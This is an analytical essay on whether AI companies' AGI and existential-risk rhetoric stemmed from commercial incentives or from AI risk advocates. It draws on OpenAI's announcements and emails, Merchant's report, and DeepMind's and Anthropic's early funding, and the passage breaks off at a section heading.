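# Commercial incentives and AGI rhetoric: would AI companies have made the same claims without AI risk advocates?

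## What the question is and what would count as evidence

Some of the largest AI companies say that they are building artificial general intelligence (AGI), an AI system that matches or exceeds people at most intellectual work. OpenAI, which makes the chatbot ChatGPT, did so on 31 March 2025, when it announced that it had raised $40 billion at a valuation of $300 billion. It titled the announcement *New funding to build towards AGI*, though it could have led with something more ordinary, such as its 500 million weekly users. OpenAI wrote that its investors' support would help “pave the way toward AGI that benefits all of humanity”.

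The question is whether AI companies would have made the same claims about AGI if AI risk advocates had never existed. A company might make such claims in a funding notice for commercial reasons. A firm that asks for $40 billion needs a prize large enough to justify the sum, and the same prize may impress the researchers it wants to hire and the politicians who might regulate it. The advocates may also have influenced the claims. From about 2000, a small group of writers and organisations argued that machines smarter than people were coming and might wipe out humanity, and some founders of AI companies knew those arguments well.

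### Terms

Definitions of AGI vary, and some are commercial. Goldman (2025), in *AGI talk is out in Silicon Valley’s latest vibe shift*, traces the term to a 1997 article by the physicist Mark Gubrud, who meant systems that rival the human brain in complexity and speed and can replace human intelligence in nearly any industrial or military operation. Shane Legg, Ben Goertzel and Peter Voss popularised the term in the early 2000s. Voss defines it as a system that can learn to do any cognitive task “that a competent human can”. OpenAI's charter defines it as a system that outperforms people at most economically valuable work. The AI Now Institute, a research group critical of the industry, cites a report that OpenAI and Microsoft had agreed that AGI would be reached once AI could generate $100 billion in profits.

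A company can therefore make AGI nearer or more distant by choosing how to define it, and the choice can have financial consequences. In August 2025, when Goldman wrote, OpenAI's contract with Microsoft still had a clause that would restrict Microsoft's access to later technology if OpenAI's board declared that the company had reached AGI.

*Superintelligence* means an AI system far more capable than people in nearly every field. A *frontier lab* is a company that trains the most capable AI models, such as OpenAI, Anthropic or Google DeepMind. *AI risk advocates* are the people and organisations that argued, mostly from about 2000 on, that advanced AI could cause human extinction or a comparable disaster. The writer Eliezer Yudkowsky and the philosopher Nick Bostrom are among the best known. The group has no clear boundary. Shane Legg, for example, helped to spread the term AGI and co-founded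 DeepMind, but had also written about the dangers of superintelligence.

*AGI rhetoric* covers any claim by a company, public or private, that it is building AGI or superintelligence, and any claim about what will follow. The word "rhetoric" does not imply lying here. On the *incentives view*, commercial rewards would have produced this rhetoric without the advocates. On the *advocates view*, the rhetoric, or the companies that use it, depended on the advocates. On a *mixed view*, commercial rewards would have produced some grand story about AI without them, but later or with different content.

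### Five kinds of claim

“AGI rhetoric” lumps together statements that may well have different origins. It helps to sort them into five kinds.

Some of the companies' claims are about what their systems can do and when. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, wrote in January 2025 that the company was “now confident we know how to build AGI”. Goldman collects similar statements from his rivals. Elon Musk thought AGI might come in 2025 or 2026, and Dario Amodei, who runs Anthropic and dislikes the term AGI, said that “powerful AI” could arrive by 2027.

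Claims of economic transformation are about how much AI could change the economy. Hindustan Times' *Selling shares, warning humanity of existential risk* reports that Anthropic argued in a draft of its prospectus (the document a company must give investors before selling shares to the public) that AI could reshape the world economy more profoundly than industrialisation, electricity and the internet did.

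AI companies also claim that their work benefits humanity. Anthropic's legal purpose, as stated in Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), the public version of its prospectus, is the responsible development of advanced AI “for the long-term benefit of humanity”. Los Angeles Times' *Anthropic says its goal is to help humanity* (2026) counts 42 uses of the phrase “Company Purpose” in the document. The company adds that it cannot assure investors that it will achieve this purpose.

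Claims of danger run against the commercial incentive. Anthropic told the same investors that AI could pose “catastrophic or existential risks to humanity”. Mills (2026), in *Anthropic's IPO outlines AI's extraordinary risks*, ranks this warning among the wildest in the history of such filings.

A rivalry claim is that another firm or country will reach AGI first. The AI Now Institute describes this logic as a kind of inevitability, in which another company will reach AGI if one does not, and America must not let China win.

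A single document can contain all five, but one cause may not explain them all. A firm selling almost anything has reason to promise that its product will transform the economy, but it is much less obvious why it would volunteer that the product might end the human race.

### Three strengths of the incentives view

The incentives view has a weak, a medium and a strong version. In the weak version, commercial incentives were enough to make AI companies tell some grand story about their product. In the medium version, they were enough to make the companies tell a story about AGI in particular, rather than one about, say, cheap automation. In the strong version, they were enough to produce the claims the companies actually made, including the extinction warnings, at roughly the time the companies made them.

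OpenAI's later funding notices show that a company can make grand commercial claims with little or no mention of AGI. OpenAI's *Scaling AI for everyone* (2026), published in February, announced $110 billion of new investment and mentioned AGI once, in a restatement of the company's mission. A month later OpenAI (2026) closed the round at $122 billion, three times the size of the 2025 round, with a valuation of $852 billion. The long announcement compared the moment to the building of electricity, highways and the internet, and described the company as core infrastructure for AI, but it contains neither “AGI” nor “superintelligence”.

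That is good evidence for the weak version. If anything, it counts slightly against the medium version, because it suggests that a company can make grand claims to investors without mentioning AGI. But this inference is shaky. By 2026 OpenAI had $2 billion of revenue a month to talk about, which a young lab does not. A public notice also need not match the private pitch. Max Tegmark, president of the Future of Life Institute, an organisation that campaigns on AI risk, told Goldman that it was “smarter for them to just talk about AGI in private with their investors”.

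Evidence for the weak version adds very little support for the strong one. The strong version can be true only if the weak version is. Suppose a reader gives the weak version an 80% chance and the strong version 10% (both numbers are invented). If she then learns for certain that the weak version is true, her credence in the strong version should rise to 10/80, or 12.5%. Nearly all of her doubt was about why the story was about AGI, why it included extinction and why it came when it did, and she has learned nothing about those questions.

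### Sincerity and selection

Executives' sincerity doesn't settle whether they would have made the same claims without AI risk advocates. Many of them probably mean what they say. When Anthropic's shares began trading in November 2026, Amodei recalled losing his father to a disease that later became curable, and promised that the company would “not bend to either business or political pressure” on safety, as quoted in Hindustan Times' *Anthropic CEO vows not to compromise on AI safety after record IPO*.

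Evidence that AI executives sincerely believe their claims about AGI would not rule out commercial incentives as the explanation, because incentives can affect which sincere beliefs the public hears. For example, a hundred people might want to start AI companies, each with an honest but different idea of what AI will become. If investors back the ten with the most ambitious ideas, researchers prefer to work for those ten, and reporters call them for comment, then after a few years the public will hear only from people who believe in AGI, even though nobody has lied. Selection also happens inside a company, where an executive has many sincere beliefs and somebody decides which of them goes in the headline. Evidence of insincerity would not settle the question either, since a cynical executive could be repeating claims that came from risk advocates.

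Anthropic's prospectus is a good case for testing this. An essay on the website The State of AI argues that talk of existential risk had little downside for Anthropic for five years, because it marked the company out as the safety-conscious lab, but that a prospectus is different because managers are legally accountable for it. On that reading, the prospectus's warning is close to a *costly signal*, an act that shows belief because someone without the belief would not accept the downside. But it is doubtful that the warning has much downside, because, as Mills notes, every company that goes public must list its risks, and a company that lists too many is safer from lawsuits than one that lists too few.

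Legal caution does not seem to explain the number of pages on risk in Anthropic's draft IPO filing. According to the Reuters report in The Straits Times, *Anthropic warns AI may pose ‘existential risks to humanity’ in IPO filing* (2026), risk factors fill about 80 of the 261 pages in the draft's main body, against about 38 of 277 for SpaceX, which owns Musk's AI company xAI. The comparison is loose because SpaceX also builds rockets. Yet in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, the blogger thezvi complains that the filing mentions existential risk only briefly, and he thinks the company played down the danger to sound like a normal business. Anthropic saw no conflict between conviction and profit, writing that “the market will reward” building safe systems. If a company believes that and is right, its sincerity doesn't show whether it needed the reward as a motive.

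### Two causes, each of them enough

Commercial incentives and AI risk advocates may both have led companies to make these claims, and either may have been enough alone. Philosophers call this *overdetermination*. Suppose rain falls on a lawn at midnight and a sprinkler on a timer waters it at five in the morning. Either would have been enough to make the grass wet at breakfast. The grass would therefore have been wet even if it hadn't rained, although the rain did wet it.

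Even if AI companies got a claim about AGI from risk advocates, they might have made it anyway. The title question is about the *counterfactual*, meaning what would have happened if one cause had been absent and everything else had stayed the same. A letter in which a founder thanks an advocate for an idea is evidence that the idea came from the advocate, but much weaker evidence that the founder would have missed it otherwise.

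Timing can help separate two causes when the final result is the same. In the lawn example, only rain had fallen by three in the morning, so the rain alone explains why the grass was wet then. It also helps to look for effects that only one cause could produce. If the sprinkler reaches only the grass, a wet pavement is evidence of rain. The claims most worth studying are therefore those that commercial incentives could easily have produced and risk advocates could not, or the reverse.

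Overdetermination is different from a case where both causes are necessary. If the advocates inspired people to found the labs and investors paid for the computers, removing either would have left no lab to make the claims.

### The test

An observation favours a view only if that view makes the observation more likely than its rivals do. It is not enough that the view can explain it. In symbols, for two rival views:

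odds after the observation = odds before × P(observation, if the incentives view is true) ÷ P(observation, if the advocates view is true)

OpenAI talked about AGI in a funding announcement in 2025. If the incentives view is true, such talk is quite likely, perhaps 80%, because it helps to sell shares, though some investors would rather hear about revenue. It is also likely if the advocates view is true, perhaps 70%, because the founders would have taken their mission from the advocates, and companies tend to repeat their mission in announcements. The likelihood ratio is 80/70, or about 1.14, so a reader who started at even odds would move only three points, to a 53% probability that the incentives view is true.

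Here is the same calculation for two other observations. All the probabilities are made up, and each row starts again from 50%.

| Observation | If incentives view is true | If advocates view is true | Ratio | Chance of incentives view afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A lab mentions AGI in a funding announcement | 80% | 70% | 1.14 | 53% |
| A founder with no link to risk advocates seeks money to build AGI | 40% | 10% | 4 | 80% |
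| A lab warns of extinction when the warning loses it customers | 5% | 20% | 0.25 | 20% |

The observations in the lower rows are rarer on either view but are much stronger evidence. Collecting many of the common observations is a poor substitute for them. Ten funding announcements that mention AGI would give a combined ratio of about 3.8 if they were independent, but they aren't, because a company's staff copy the mission statement from one announcement to the next.

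If a view makes AGI talk 80% likely, it makes silence only 20% likely, so silence should count against it. OpenAI's announcement of March 2026 did not mention AGI. With the same made-up numbers, that observation has a ratio of 20/30, and the two announcements together leave the reader at 43%, not far from where she began. The incentives view is easy to stretch to fit both talk and silence. When labs talk about AGI, critics call it a sales pitch. When Altman told an interviewer in the summer of 2025 that AGI was “not a super-useful term”, Tegmark told Goldman that this was a way to avoid regulation. Either charge may be correct, but someone who counts both talk and silence as support for the incentives view is no longer testing it.

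### Timeline

- **2010:** Demis Hassabis, Shane Legg and Mustafa Suleyman found DeepMind in London; some of its first investors moved in AI risk circles. Google buys it in 2014.
- **December 2015:** OpenAI starts as a non-profit. In the founding statement, which the AI Now Institute quotes, it sets the possible benefits of human-level AI beside the possible damage.
- **2019:** OpenAI creates a profit-making arm, and Microsoft invests $1 billion.
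- **2021:** Former OpenAI executives, among them Dario and Daniela Amodei, found Anthropic.
- **November 2022:** OpenAI releases ChatGPT.
- **March 2023:** Musk founds xAI with the aim of building AGI. Microsoft researchers claim to see “sparks” of AGI in OpenAI's model GPT-4.
- **2025:** OpenAI raises $40 billion “to build towards AGI” in March. By August Altman is playing the term down.
- **November 2026:** OpenAI takes in about $11 billion at a valuation of $1.25 trillion, according to Nairametrics' *OpenAI secures $11 billion in fresh funding at $1.25 trillion valuation* (2026); xAI has by now merged with SpaceX. On 19 November Anthropic lists on the Nasdaq exchange and raises $81.3 billion, the largest initial public offering in history by the account in CBS News' *Anthropic shares jump in Nasdaq trading debut after record IPO* (2026).

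## The view that commercial incentives would have been enough

Most people who defend the incentives view are critics of the AI industry, interested mainly in who profits from talk of AGI. The longest statement of the view is *AI Generated Business* (Merchant, 2024), a report by a technology journalist for the AI Now Institute. Merchant wanted to explain how companies such as OpenAI would make money, and decided that this required explaining AGI. OpenAI had no business model before it released the image generator DALL-E and then ChatGPT, and in 2019 Altman admitted that he had no idea how it would earn revenue. But it did have a story about a machine that could do whatever a person can, and in Merchant's account that story attracted investors, recruits and press coverage, and later helped to sell software to businesses.

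The AI Now Institute later built a chapter on Merchant's report. The chapter calls AGI "the argument to end all other arguments", because a promise to solve every problem can justify almost any expense or harm. For example, it cites Eric Schmidt, Google's former chief executive, who dismissed the climate harm from data centres, arguing that people are bad at cooperating to stop climate change and AGI has a better chance of solving it.

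In *Foolhardy at best, and deceptive and dangerous at worst*, an extract from their book *The AI Con*, Bender and Hanna (2025) argue that talk of conscious machines is a tactic for selling AI in a crowded market. Venture investors put $41.5 billion into generative AI firms in 2023. In *How AGI became the most consequential conspiracy theory of our time*, an essay for MIT Technology Review, Heaven (2025) compares belief in AGI to a conspiracy theory. AGI has no fixed definition and its predicted arrival date keeps changing, so nobody can debunk it. Heaven thinks the myth serves the companies that spread it.

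None of these writers asks outright what would have happened without AI risk advocates. Their case has to be put together from parts, and it goes roughly like this:

1. Training large AI systems costs more than a young lab can earn, so the lab depends on investors.
2. Investors, recruits and customers favour the company that offers the largest prize.
3. AGI is about the largest prize anyone can offer, and nobody can soon show that the offer is empty.
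4. Labs that promise AGI therefore grow faster, and their rivals copy them.
5. A warning that AGI may be dangerous makes the product sound powerful and the company sound responsible.
6. So AI companies would have promised AGI, and warned about it, even if risk advocates had never existed.

The critics argue at length that AGI talk is useful to companies, but much less for their conclusion that commercial incentives would have produced it without AI risk advocates. Its usefulness doesn't establish that conclusion, because a company can profit from an idea it would never have had by itself.

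### Why a vague and distant promise lasts

*Deep Hype in Artificial General Intelligence* (Belsunces Gonçalves, 2025) is the main source of the claim that nobody can refute the promise of AGI. *Deep hype* is his term for a promise to transform civilisation at some undefined time, so there is never a date when investors can check it. Ordinary hype raises expectations for a product or a breakthrough, and investors leave when the product disappoints.

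AGI suits deep hype because people disagree about what it is, what it would be used for, when it will arrive and how it would make money. He also points to uncertainty about its consequences for government, the economy, relations between states, human survival and ethics. Each of these uncertainties leaves room for a new promise when people stop believing an old one. The maker of a narrowly defined product, such as insulin, has no such room and would find it harder to recover from a failure. The visible progress of chatbots also makes AGI more believable.

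A small calculation shows how much a distant date helps. Suppose an investor gives a promise a 50% chance of being sound. If it is sound, she thinks the product is equally likely to arrive at any time in the next *N* years. After *t* years without the product:

credence = 0.5 × (1 − t/N) ÷ (1 − 0.5 × t/N)

If an ordinary product is due within two years and hasn't arrived by then, the investor's credence falls to zero. If AGI is due within twenty years, her credence is still 47% after two years without it and 43% after five. These numbers are invented, but other numbers would give a similar pattern. The example also assumes that the definition of AGI and the due date stay fixed. If the company can change either, her credence need not fall at all.

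A long timeline also protects honest forecasts, since someone who correctly predicts a technology twenty years ahead will have nothing to show after two. Deep hype therefore explains how a promise can survive, whatever its source and whether or not it is true. Belsunces Gonçalves names nuclear fusion, quantum computing and brain-computer interfaces as similar cases, and investors kept funding those without being motivated by a fear of extinction.

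His theory has more trouble explaining forecasts as near as Musk's and Amodei's, which anyone can soon check. Belsunces Gonçalves replies that companies present AGI as near enough to make investors hurry but far enough away to avoid being held to account. That may well be true, but the explanation would fit any date an executive could name. He also relies on executives' statements and company documents, and has no data on how investors reacted to them.

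### Merchant's timeline

As evidence, Merchant traces what OpenAI claimed to be building in its announcements from 2015 to 2024. At its launch in December 2015 OpenAI wrote of “human-level AI”, and in 2016 of “safe AI”. In April 2018 it published its Charter, a statement of principles, and from then on its mission was about AGI.

He thinks that OpenAI needed a stronger word because “AI” had become too familiar to excite anyone. Tech Policy Press' *The Myth of AGI* also argues that the term was overexposed. John McCarthy had also been looking for money when he coined “AI”. The Charter's definition of AGI suited customers as well, because employers could see a system that outperforms people at most economically valuable work as a way to replace much of their workforce.

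Merchant's main finding is that OpenAI used the term AGI most often “at crucial junctures in the company’s fundraising history”, or when it wanted to remind reporters what was at stake. OpenAI published its Charter seven weeks after announcing that Musk, thought to be its largest donor, was leaving. AGI was prominent again in March 2019, when OpenAI set up its for-profit arm, and in July 2019, when it appeared in the headline about Microsoft's $1 billion investment.

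Merchant's quotations match OpenAI's pages where the two can be compared. He quotes the Charter as OpenAI still publishes it, and The Next Web's *The AI company Elon Musk co-founded intends to create machines* (2018) confirms the date, with a report on the new charter on 10 April. His timeline places OpenAI's mission to “build safe AI” slightly late, in July, when OpenAI (2016) published it on 20 June.

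Two of his interpretations are weaker. He writes that the Charter came just before the restructuring, but OpenAI (2019) announced the new structure on 11 March 2019, eleven months after the Charter. He also sees a shift of emphasis from safety to power. The July 2019 announcement does emphasize power, with a comparison to Curie, Turing and Bach. But the mission statement kept the word “safe”, changing from building “safe AI” in 2016 to building “safe AGI” in 2019.

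Merchant has good evidence for linking AGI and money in March 2019. On the day of the restructuring, two of the founders, Brockman and Sutskever, stated openly in *The OpenAI Mission* that the new structure was meant in particular to raise more capital for the attempt to build safe AGI.

### Counting the quiet periods

Merchant writes “most often” but gives no count. To support the claim, he would need to know how often OpenAI mentioned AGI when it was not raising money. If AGI appeared in 60% of funding announcements and 60% of the company's other communications, OpenAI would not have been mentioning it more often when raising money.

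His report contains enough for a crude check. I count the announcements from the Charter onwards whose wording he describes, except a customer story about a firm that happens to be called MavenAGI. Three of them, from March 2019, July 2019 and January 2023, concern money or restructuring. The other five are the Charter and the announcements of Amodei's departure in 2020, the launches of DALL-E and ChatGPT, and a safety committee that OpenAI set up in May 2024 after a run of scandals. I add to these OpenAI's *Planning for AGI and beyond*, a long 2023 statement that he leaves out and that was not about funding.

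| OpenAI's announcements, April 2018 to May 2024 | AGI named | AGI not named |
|---|---|---|
| About money or restructuring | 2 | 1 |
| About anything else | 3 | 3 |

That is two-thirds against a half. The difference favours Merchant, but one more funding announcement that didn't mention AGI would erase it, and for several of the nine the count relies on the passages he chose to quote. Adding the three funding announcements from 2025 and 2026 described earlier brings the funding count to four out of six, still two-thirds. A proper test would count every post on OpenAI's website.

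The exception in the first row is awkward for Merchant's argument because the deal was so large. He notes himself that OpenAI did not mention AGI when it announced Microsoft's $10 billion investment in January 2023, the biggest deal it had made. He suggests that the term returned two months later, in Microsoft's paper on "sparks" of AGI, because ChatGPT's growth may have been slowing and Microsoft had products to publicise. He may be right, but if a juncture can be a deal, a scandal or a slowdown, most months at a fast-growing company will contain one.

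A narrower version of his claim would be easier to test. A lab with no revenue needs the AGI story more than a lab with paying customers, so its talk of AGI should fade as sales grow. OpenAI shows some signs of this. An unofficial blog post, *OpenAI Rewrote Its Charter for a World That Already Changed* (2026), counts twelve mentions of AGI in the Charter and two in the principles that replaced it in April 2026. But this is only one company and two documents, and the advocates view could also explain the decline, as a company drifting from its founders' ideas.

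### What the founders wrote before the Charter

OpenAI's founders did not start out using AGI as a marketing term, though Merchant writes that it had become purely that by 2024. Emails that OpenAI (2024) published in its legal fight with Musk show the founders using the term among themselves at least ten months before the Charter. In a June 2017 update to Musk, Ilya Sutskever, OpenAI's chief scientist, described self-play, in which an AI system improves by competing against copies of itself, as a key path to AGI. A month later he wrote to Musk and Greg Brockman, another founder, about “The business of building AGI”, and estimated that it would take less than $10 billion of hardware.

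OpenAI had probably used the term in public by then, or soon after. An undated version of its website described OpenAI as a non-profit “discovering and enacting the path to safe artificial general intelligence”. The page lists 60 staff, which fits the second half of 2017, since Sutskever counted 55 in July and planned for 80 by January. So the Charter made AGI official, but Merchant is probably wrong that it was the first time OpenAI put the term at the centre of its mission.

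The emails contain some salesmanship. Musk was paying for much of the work, and Sutskever ended his July email by asking how to find more capital. But on 20 September 2017, Brockman and Sutskever told Musk that his terms for a profit-making company could give him absolute control over AGI, and that they wanted to avoid an “AGI dictatorship”. Nine minutes later, by the time stamps, Musk replied that he would stop funding them unless they committed to staying a non-profit or left to do something on their own. Raising their worries about AGI put their largest source of money at risk, which is hard to see as marketing, though OpenAI chose which emails to publish.

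The best evidence for Merchant's argument may be an email he doesn't mention, which OpenAI published in the same month as his report. On 31 January 2018, ten weeks before the Charter, Brockman told Musk that, judging from talks with possible funders, he and Sutskever could persuade reputable people that AGI might really happen within ten years, and that those people had a “very large appetite for investments”. He also wrote, “Our biggest tool is the moral high ground.” To keep it, he proposed that OpenAI try to remain a non-profit and put more effort into safety, since it would not matter who won “if everyone dies”. Brockman seems to have believed in the danger and also to have seen that taking it seriously would help OpenAI.

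The emails also complicate the first step of the argument, that labs promise AGI because they need money. By OpenAI's account of 2017, its founders already wanted to build AGI, and they looked for investors only after their research convinced them that it would take billions of dollars of computing. A non-profit with 55 staff and no such goal could have carried on with cheaper research. Needing that money gave the founders good reason to keep talking about AGI, but it can't explain why they had already made AGI their goal.

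Merchant answers that OpenAI had business motives from the start, whatever its legal form, and that Musk and Altman founded it partly to hold back Google, which had bought DeepMind and led the field. In a May 2015 email to Musk, which Merchant quotes, Altman wrote that if someone is going to build AI, it would be good for someone other than Google to do it first. The email shows rivalry, but Altman could have wanted to beat Google for profit or because he feared what Google would do with AGI.

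### Whether a warning helps to sell the product

A company's position in the market seems to affect whether presenting AI as dangerous is good publicity. Merchant argues that OpenAI benefited from presenting itself as the careful guardian of a dangerous technology, because this led the press to treat its releases so seriously. His main example is its handling of the text generator GPT-2 in 2019. But he also reports that Google held back its chatbot, partly because it feared public anxiety and bad press. When Blake Lemoine, a Google engineer, claimed in 2022 that the company's language model was sentient, Google denied it and later fired him for leaking information. If claims about sentience are a tactic for selling AI, as Bender and Hanna think, Google passed up a chance to use it.

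Merchant's account can explain this better than theirs can. A newcomer has little to lose from public fear of AI and can direct it at the market leader, which has products to protect. On that reading, commercial incentives would lead challengers to warn about AI and incumbents to offer reassurance.

Even a challenger's warning works only on people who already find the danger believable. A lab gains little from being the safe one if nobody worries about the others. Bender and Hanna suggest that the worry comes from films like *The Matrix*, and films must have helped. But *The Matrix* came out in 1999 and *2001: A Space Odyssey* in 1968, so such films do not explain why technology executives started to warn of extinction in 2014 and 2015.

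### Bystanders or accomplices

The critics disagree about how much risk advocates contributed to the companies' claims. Merchant's report gives them almost no role. He says it is “immaterial” whether people at OpenAI believe in the risks, since the risks serve marketing either way. Yet he starts the story before OpenAI, when superintelligent AI was already a fashionable worry among Silicon Valley's elite. His source for this is a notice that *Superintelligence*, by the risk advocate Nick Bostrom, had become a bestseller. His timeline of OpenAI's formation also begins in 2012 with Hassabis, who by several accounts got Musk interested in AI by describing its dangers. Musk may have used the fear of AI against Google, but by Merchant's own account he got that fear from someone else.

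Bender and Hanna write that many venture capitalists are following fashion, but that others are “true believers” with fortunes to spend, among them Musk and the investor Marc Andreessen. They say both men think AGI could end humanity if done badly. This seems inconsistent with Andreessen's 2023 manifesto, in which he describes slowing AI down as a form of murder, as quoted by Belsunces Gonçalves. Investors who fund AGI because they believe in it have a different motive from those who want a return, and if AI risk advocates persuaded them, their funding depended on those advocates.

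Belsunces Gonçalves treats the advocates as fellow promoters of AGI. In his history, free-market technologists championed AGI together with *longtermists*, who hold that protecting the far future is a moral priority, and deep hype draws on exaggerated fears as much as on exaggerated hopes. However, he wrongly places the Future of Life Institute's open letter calling for a pause in AI training six days after Altman's testimony to the US Senate. The letter is from 22 March 2023, about eight weeks before the testimony on 16 May. His order makes it look as though the campaigners joined in after OpenAI had raised the alarm.

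The AI Now Institute goes furthest, claiming that the people most vocal about existential risk have done as much as anyone to speed the industry along. It argues that their warnings make flawed systems look all-powerful, encourage the idea of a race with China, and draw attention to the products these people oppose.

If the advocates did as much as anyone to promote AGI, that counts against the incentives view, because without them the industry would have grown more slowly or made different claims unless somebody else had promoted it instead. The AI Now Institute doesn't say who that would have been. Calling the advocates accomplices is a criticism of them, but as a claim about causes it fits the mixed view.

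### How far the argument gets

The critics make a convincing case for the weak version of the incentives view, that commerce was enough to produce some grand story about AI. Labs needed large sums, investors of the 2010s were used to backing grand plans with no profits, and vague promises are hard to refute. The AI Now Institute adds an older example. In the 1980s the Reagan administration spent a billion dollars on the Strategic Computing Initiative, which promised general advances in AI much like those now promised for AGI. Military ambition, fear of Japan and hopes for private industry motivated it. Because it was a government programme, it is weak evidence of how companies behave, but it shows that a promise on this scale could attract money before the risk advocates had organised.

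The medium version, that commercial incentives were enough to produce a story about AGI in particular, is plausible but unproven. Companies could have found the idea without the advocates. Goertzel, who helped to popularise the term, opposes regulating AGI and expects it to let people upload their minds and spread to the stars. A lab that wanted a grander term than "AI" could have adopted "AGI" from him. Brockman's email shows that the idea appealed to investors by early 2018. But the founders who made the pitch already believed in AGI and feared it, so we cannot infer from OpenAI what founders without that fear would have pitched.

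The critics add little support for the strong version of this view, which holds that commercial incentives alone were enough to produce the claims companies made, when they made them. They show how a company can use a warning of extinction once people take the danger seriously, but they don't explain why people came to do so. They also can't explain the timing. In February 2015, about two years before OpenAI realized it would need billions of dollars, Altman called superhuman machine intelligence probably the greatest threat to humanity's continued existence.

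## The view that risk advocates made the difference, and views in between

Most of the evidence for the view that risk advocates made the difference comes from the early history of DeepMind, OpenAI and Anthropic. A risk advocate introduced DeepMind's founders to their main investor. Writing about AI risk helped convince two of OpenAI's founders that superintelligence was a pressing problem, and people who shared that worry invested hundreds of millions of dollars in Anthropic. If the three labs would not exist without risk advocates, then neither would much of the past decade's AGI rhetoric, even if that rhetoric has since been profitable.

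### DeepMind's first investors

In August 2010 Demis Hassabis gave a talk about building AGI at the Singularity Summit in San Francisco. The *Singularity* is a supposed moment when machines begin improving themselves so fast that nobody can foresee what follows. Yudkowsky's institute ran the summit, and the investor Peter Thiel paid for it. According to Hodson's *DeepMind and Google*, Hassabis had spent a year trying to get an invitation, and the talk was mostly an excuse to get a minute with Thiel.

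Legg introduced Hassabis to Yudkowsky at the summit, and Yudkowsky introduced Legg and Hassabis to Thiel, according to Sebastian Mallaby's biography of Hassabis, as retold in millicosm's *Book Review*. DT Next's *Doomsdai* and Alton's *The end is nigh* also credit Yudkowsky with the introduction. Hassabis still had to hold Thiel's attention. According to Business Insider, he talked to Thiel at a party in Thiel's house about the different strengths of the bishop and the knight in chess, a remark he had been preparing for a year, and Thiel agreed to meet the founders the next day. Thiel invested £1.4 million of the £2 million that DeepMind raised.

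Almost every investor Hassabis approached refused, according to Tremendous' *Why almost every investor passed on DeepMind* (2026), a blog post by an angel investor who thinks the refusals were reasonable because DeepMind had no product or revenue. This counts against the incentives view, because if promising AGI had been an easy way to raise money in 2010, Hassabis probably wouldn't have needed to spend a year working on his chess conversation.

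Yudkowsky's circle gave DeepMind the chance to meet Thiel, but he did not invest to guard against dangerous machines. Hodson reports that at the 2009 summit Thiel said his biggest fear was not a robot uprising but that the Singularity would take too long to arrive, because the world needed new technology to ward off economic decline. According to *Book review*, a longer discussion of Mallaby's biography, Thiel also liked DeepMind because few others did, and by late 2012 he had stopped investing because it had become too expensive and too mainstream.

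Hassabis also formed his goal independently of the advocates, before Yudkowsky's institute existed. According to UX Magazine's *Inside The Infinity Machine*, he read *Gödel, Escher, Bach*, a book about minds and machines, at Cambridge in 1994 and decided that formal logic could not be the whole answer to building intelligence. In 1997, soon after IBM's computer Deep Blue beat the world chess champion, he told a Japanese board-game master that he would one day build a program to beat the best human Go player.

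Jaan Tallinn, a founding engineer of Skype who funds work on AI risk, is a clearer example of a worried investor, but his stake in DeepMind was small. *What did AI Safety's specific funding of AGI R&D labs lead to?* lists him and Musk as seed investors in the company, but Tallinn says that he missed the first round and that his fund invested in the next two, ending up with about 1%.

### What Musk and Altman owed to risk writing

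Hassabis drew Musk to AI with talk of its dangers, and Musk bought a stake in DeepMind. In early 2014 he tried to buy the whole company, supposedly to safeguard it for humanity, but Google bought it instead. *Book review* describes his quarrel with Google co-founder Larry Page, who thought it "speciesist" to worry about AI replacing people. *Superintelligence FAQ* reports that Musk also called superintelligence “our greatest existential threat” and gave $10 million to research on the danger. According to Mallaby, he then attended a meeting of DeepMind's safety board and used what he heard about the company's plans to help start a rival.

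Resentment may explain a good deal of this. Musk stayed bitter about his failed bid and called Hassabis an evil genius, citing a computer game called *Evil Genius* that Hassabis had once worked on. But a grudge alone would more likely have led Musk to start an ordinary competitor. Instead, he helped found a non-profit that promised to develop AI for everyone's benefit, which suggests that he also believed some of what he said about the danger.

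Altman acknowledged AI risk advocates in writing before OpenAI existed. He warned about superhuman machine intelligence in the first of two posts from early 2015; the full text of both is in *Sam Altman's 2015 blog posts Machine Intelligence*. He called Bostrom's *Superintelligence* the best thing he had seen on the topic. The seven people he thanked for reading drafts included Dario Amodei (“especially Dario”), Luke Muehlhauser, who ran Yudkowsky's institute, and Holden Karnofsky, whose charitable grants would soon support research on AI risk. He also argued, much as Bostrom had, that a machine could kill everyone without being evil because it needed resources for some other goal, just as people wash bacteria off their hands without hating them.

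The timing of Altman's posts supports the view that risk advocates made the difference. When he wrote them, he ran Y Combinator, a firm that invests in start-ups. He thought the technology was probably decades away, wrote that a good outcome was not the default, and asked governments to regulate. He had no AI lab or product to promote, so these claims seem unlikely to have been marketing.

The posts also show influences from outside risk circles. As a student in Stanford's AI lab, Altman had learned that programs often reach their goals in ways nobody predicted. His adviser had been excited about machine intelligence because brain research suggested that a single algorithm might underlie all intelligence. Recent results in image captioning and video games had also impressed Altman. So the advocates may have given Altman his fear of machine intelligence more than his belief that it was possible.

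In early 2023 Altman went much further. He tweeted that Yudkowsky had “done more to accelerate AGI than anyone else” and might one day deserve a Nobel Peace Prize, according to Digitalwala India's *Open AI Dangerous Technology* (2023), a reposted press article. DT Next adds his remark that Yudkowsky was “critical in the decision to start OpenAI”, and TIME reports that he posted a selfie with Yudkowsky that February. Altman may have been teasing. Yudkowsky had said that he cried when OpenAI was founded, so the thanks could be read as a taunt. The remarks are weak evidence on their own, because they may have been a joke, came eight years after the events, and were made by someone who gained from making his fiercest critic look like an accomplice. But the posts from 2015 support the serious part of what Altman said, and he had no such reason to flatter anyone then.

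Risk advocates contributed more directly to Anthropic. According to *Empire of AI* (2025), it split from OpenAI partly because Amodei and his co-founders took very seriously the possibility that AI could devastate civilisation, and thought Altman did not. Some of Anthropic's funding came from people with similar concerns. *What did AI Safety's specific funding of AGI R&D labs lead to?* counts $500 million from FTX, a cryptocurrency exchange whose founder was a prominent *effective altruist* (a member of a movement that tries to work out how to do the most good), and further investments from Tallinn and from Dustin Moskovitz, a co-founder of Facebook who funds effective altruist causes. OpenAI had received a $30 million grant from Open Philanthropy, which Moskovitz funded, but Microsoft invested far more in 2019, $1 billion. Anthropic's early backers also included Eric Schmidt, who was not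 a risk advocate. Once the labs needed billions, most of the money had to come from sources other than risk advocates.

### Three labs, or any lab

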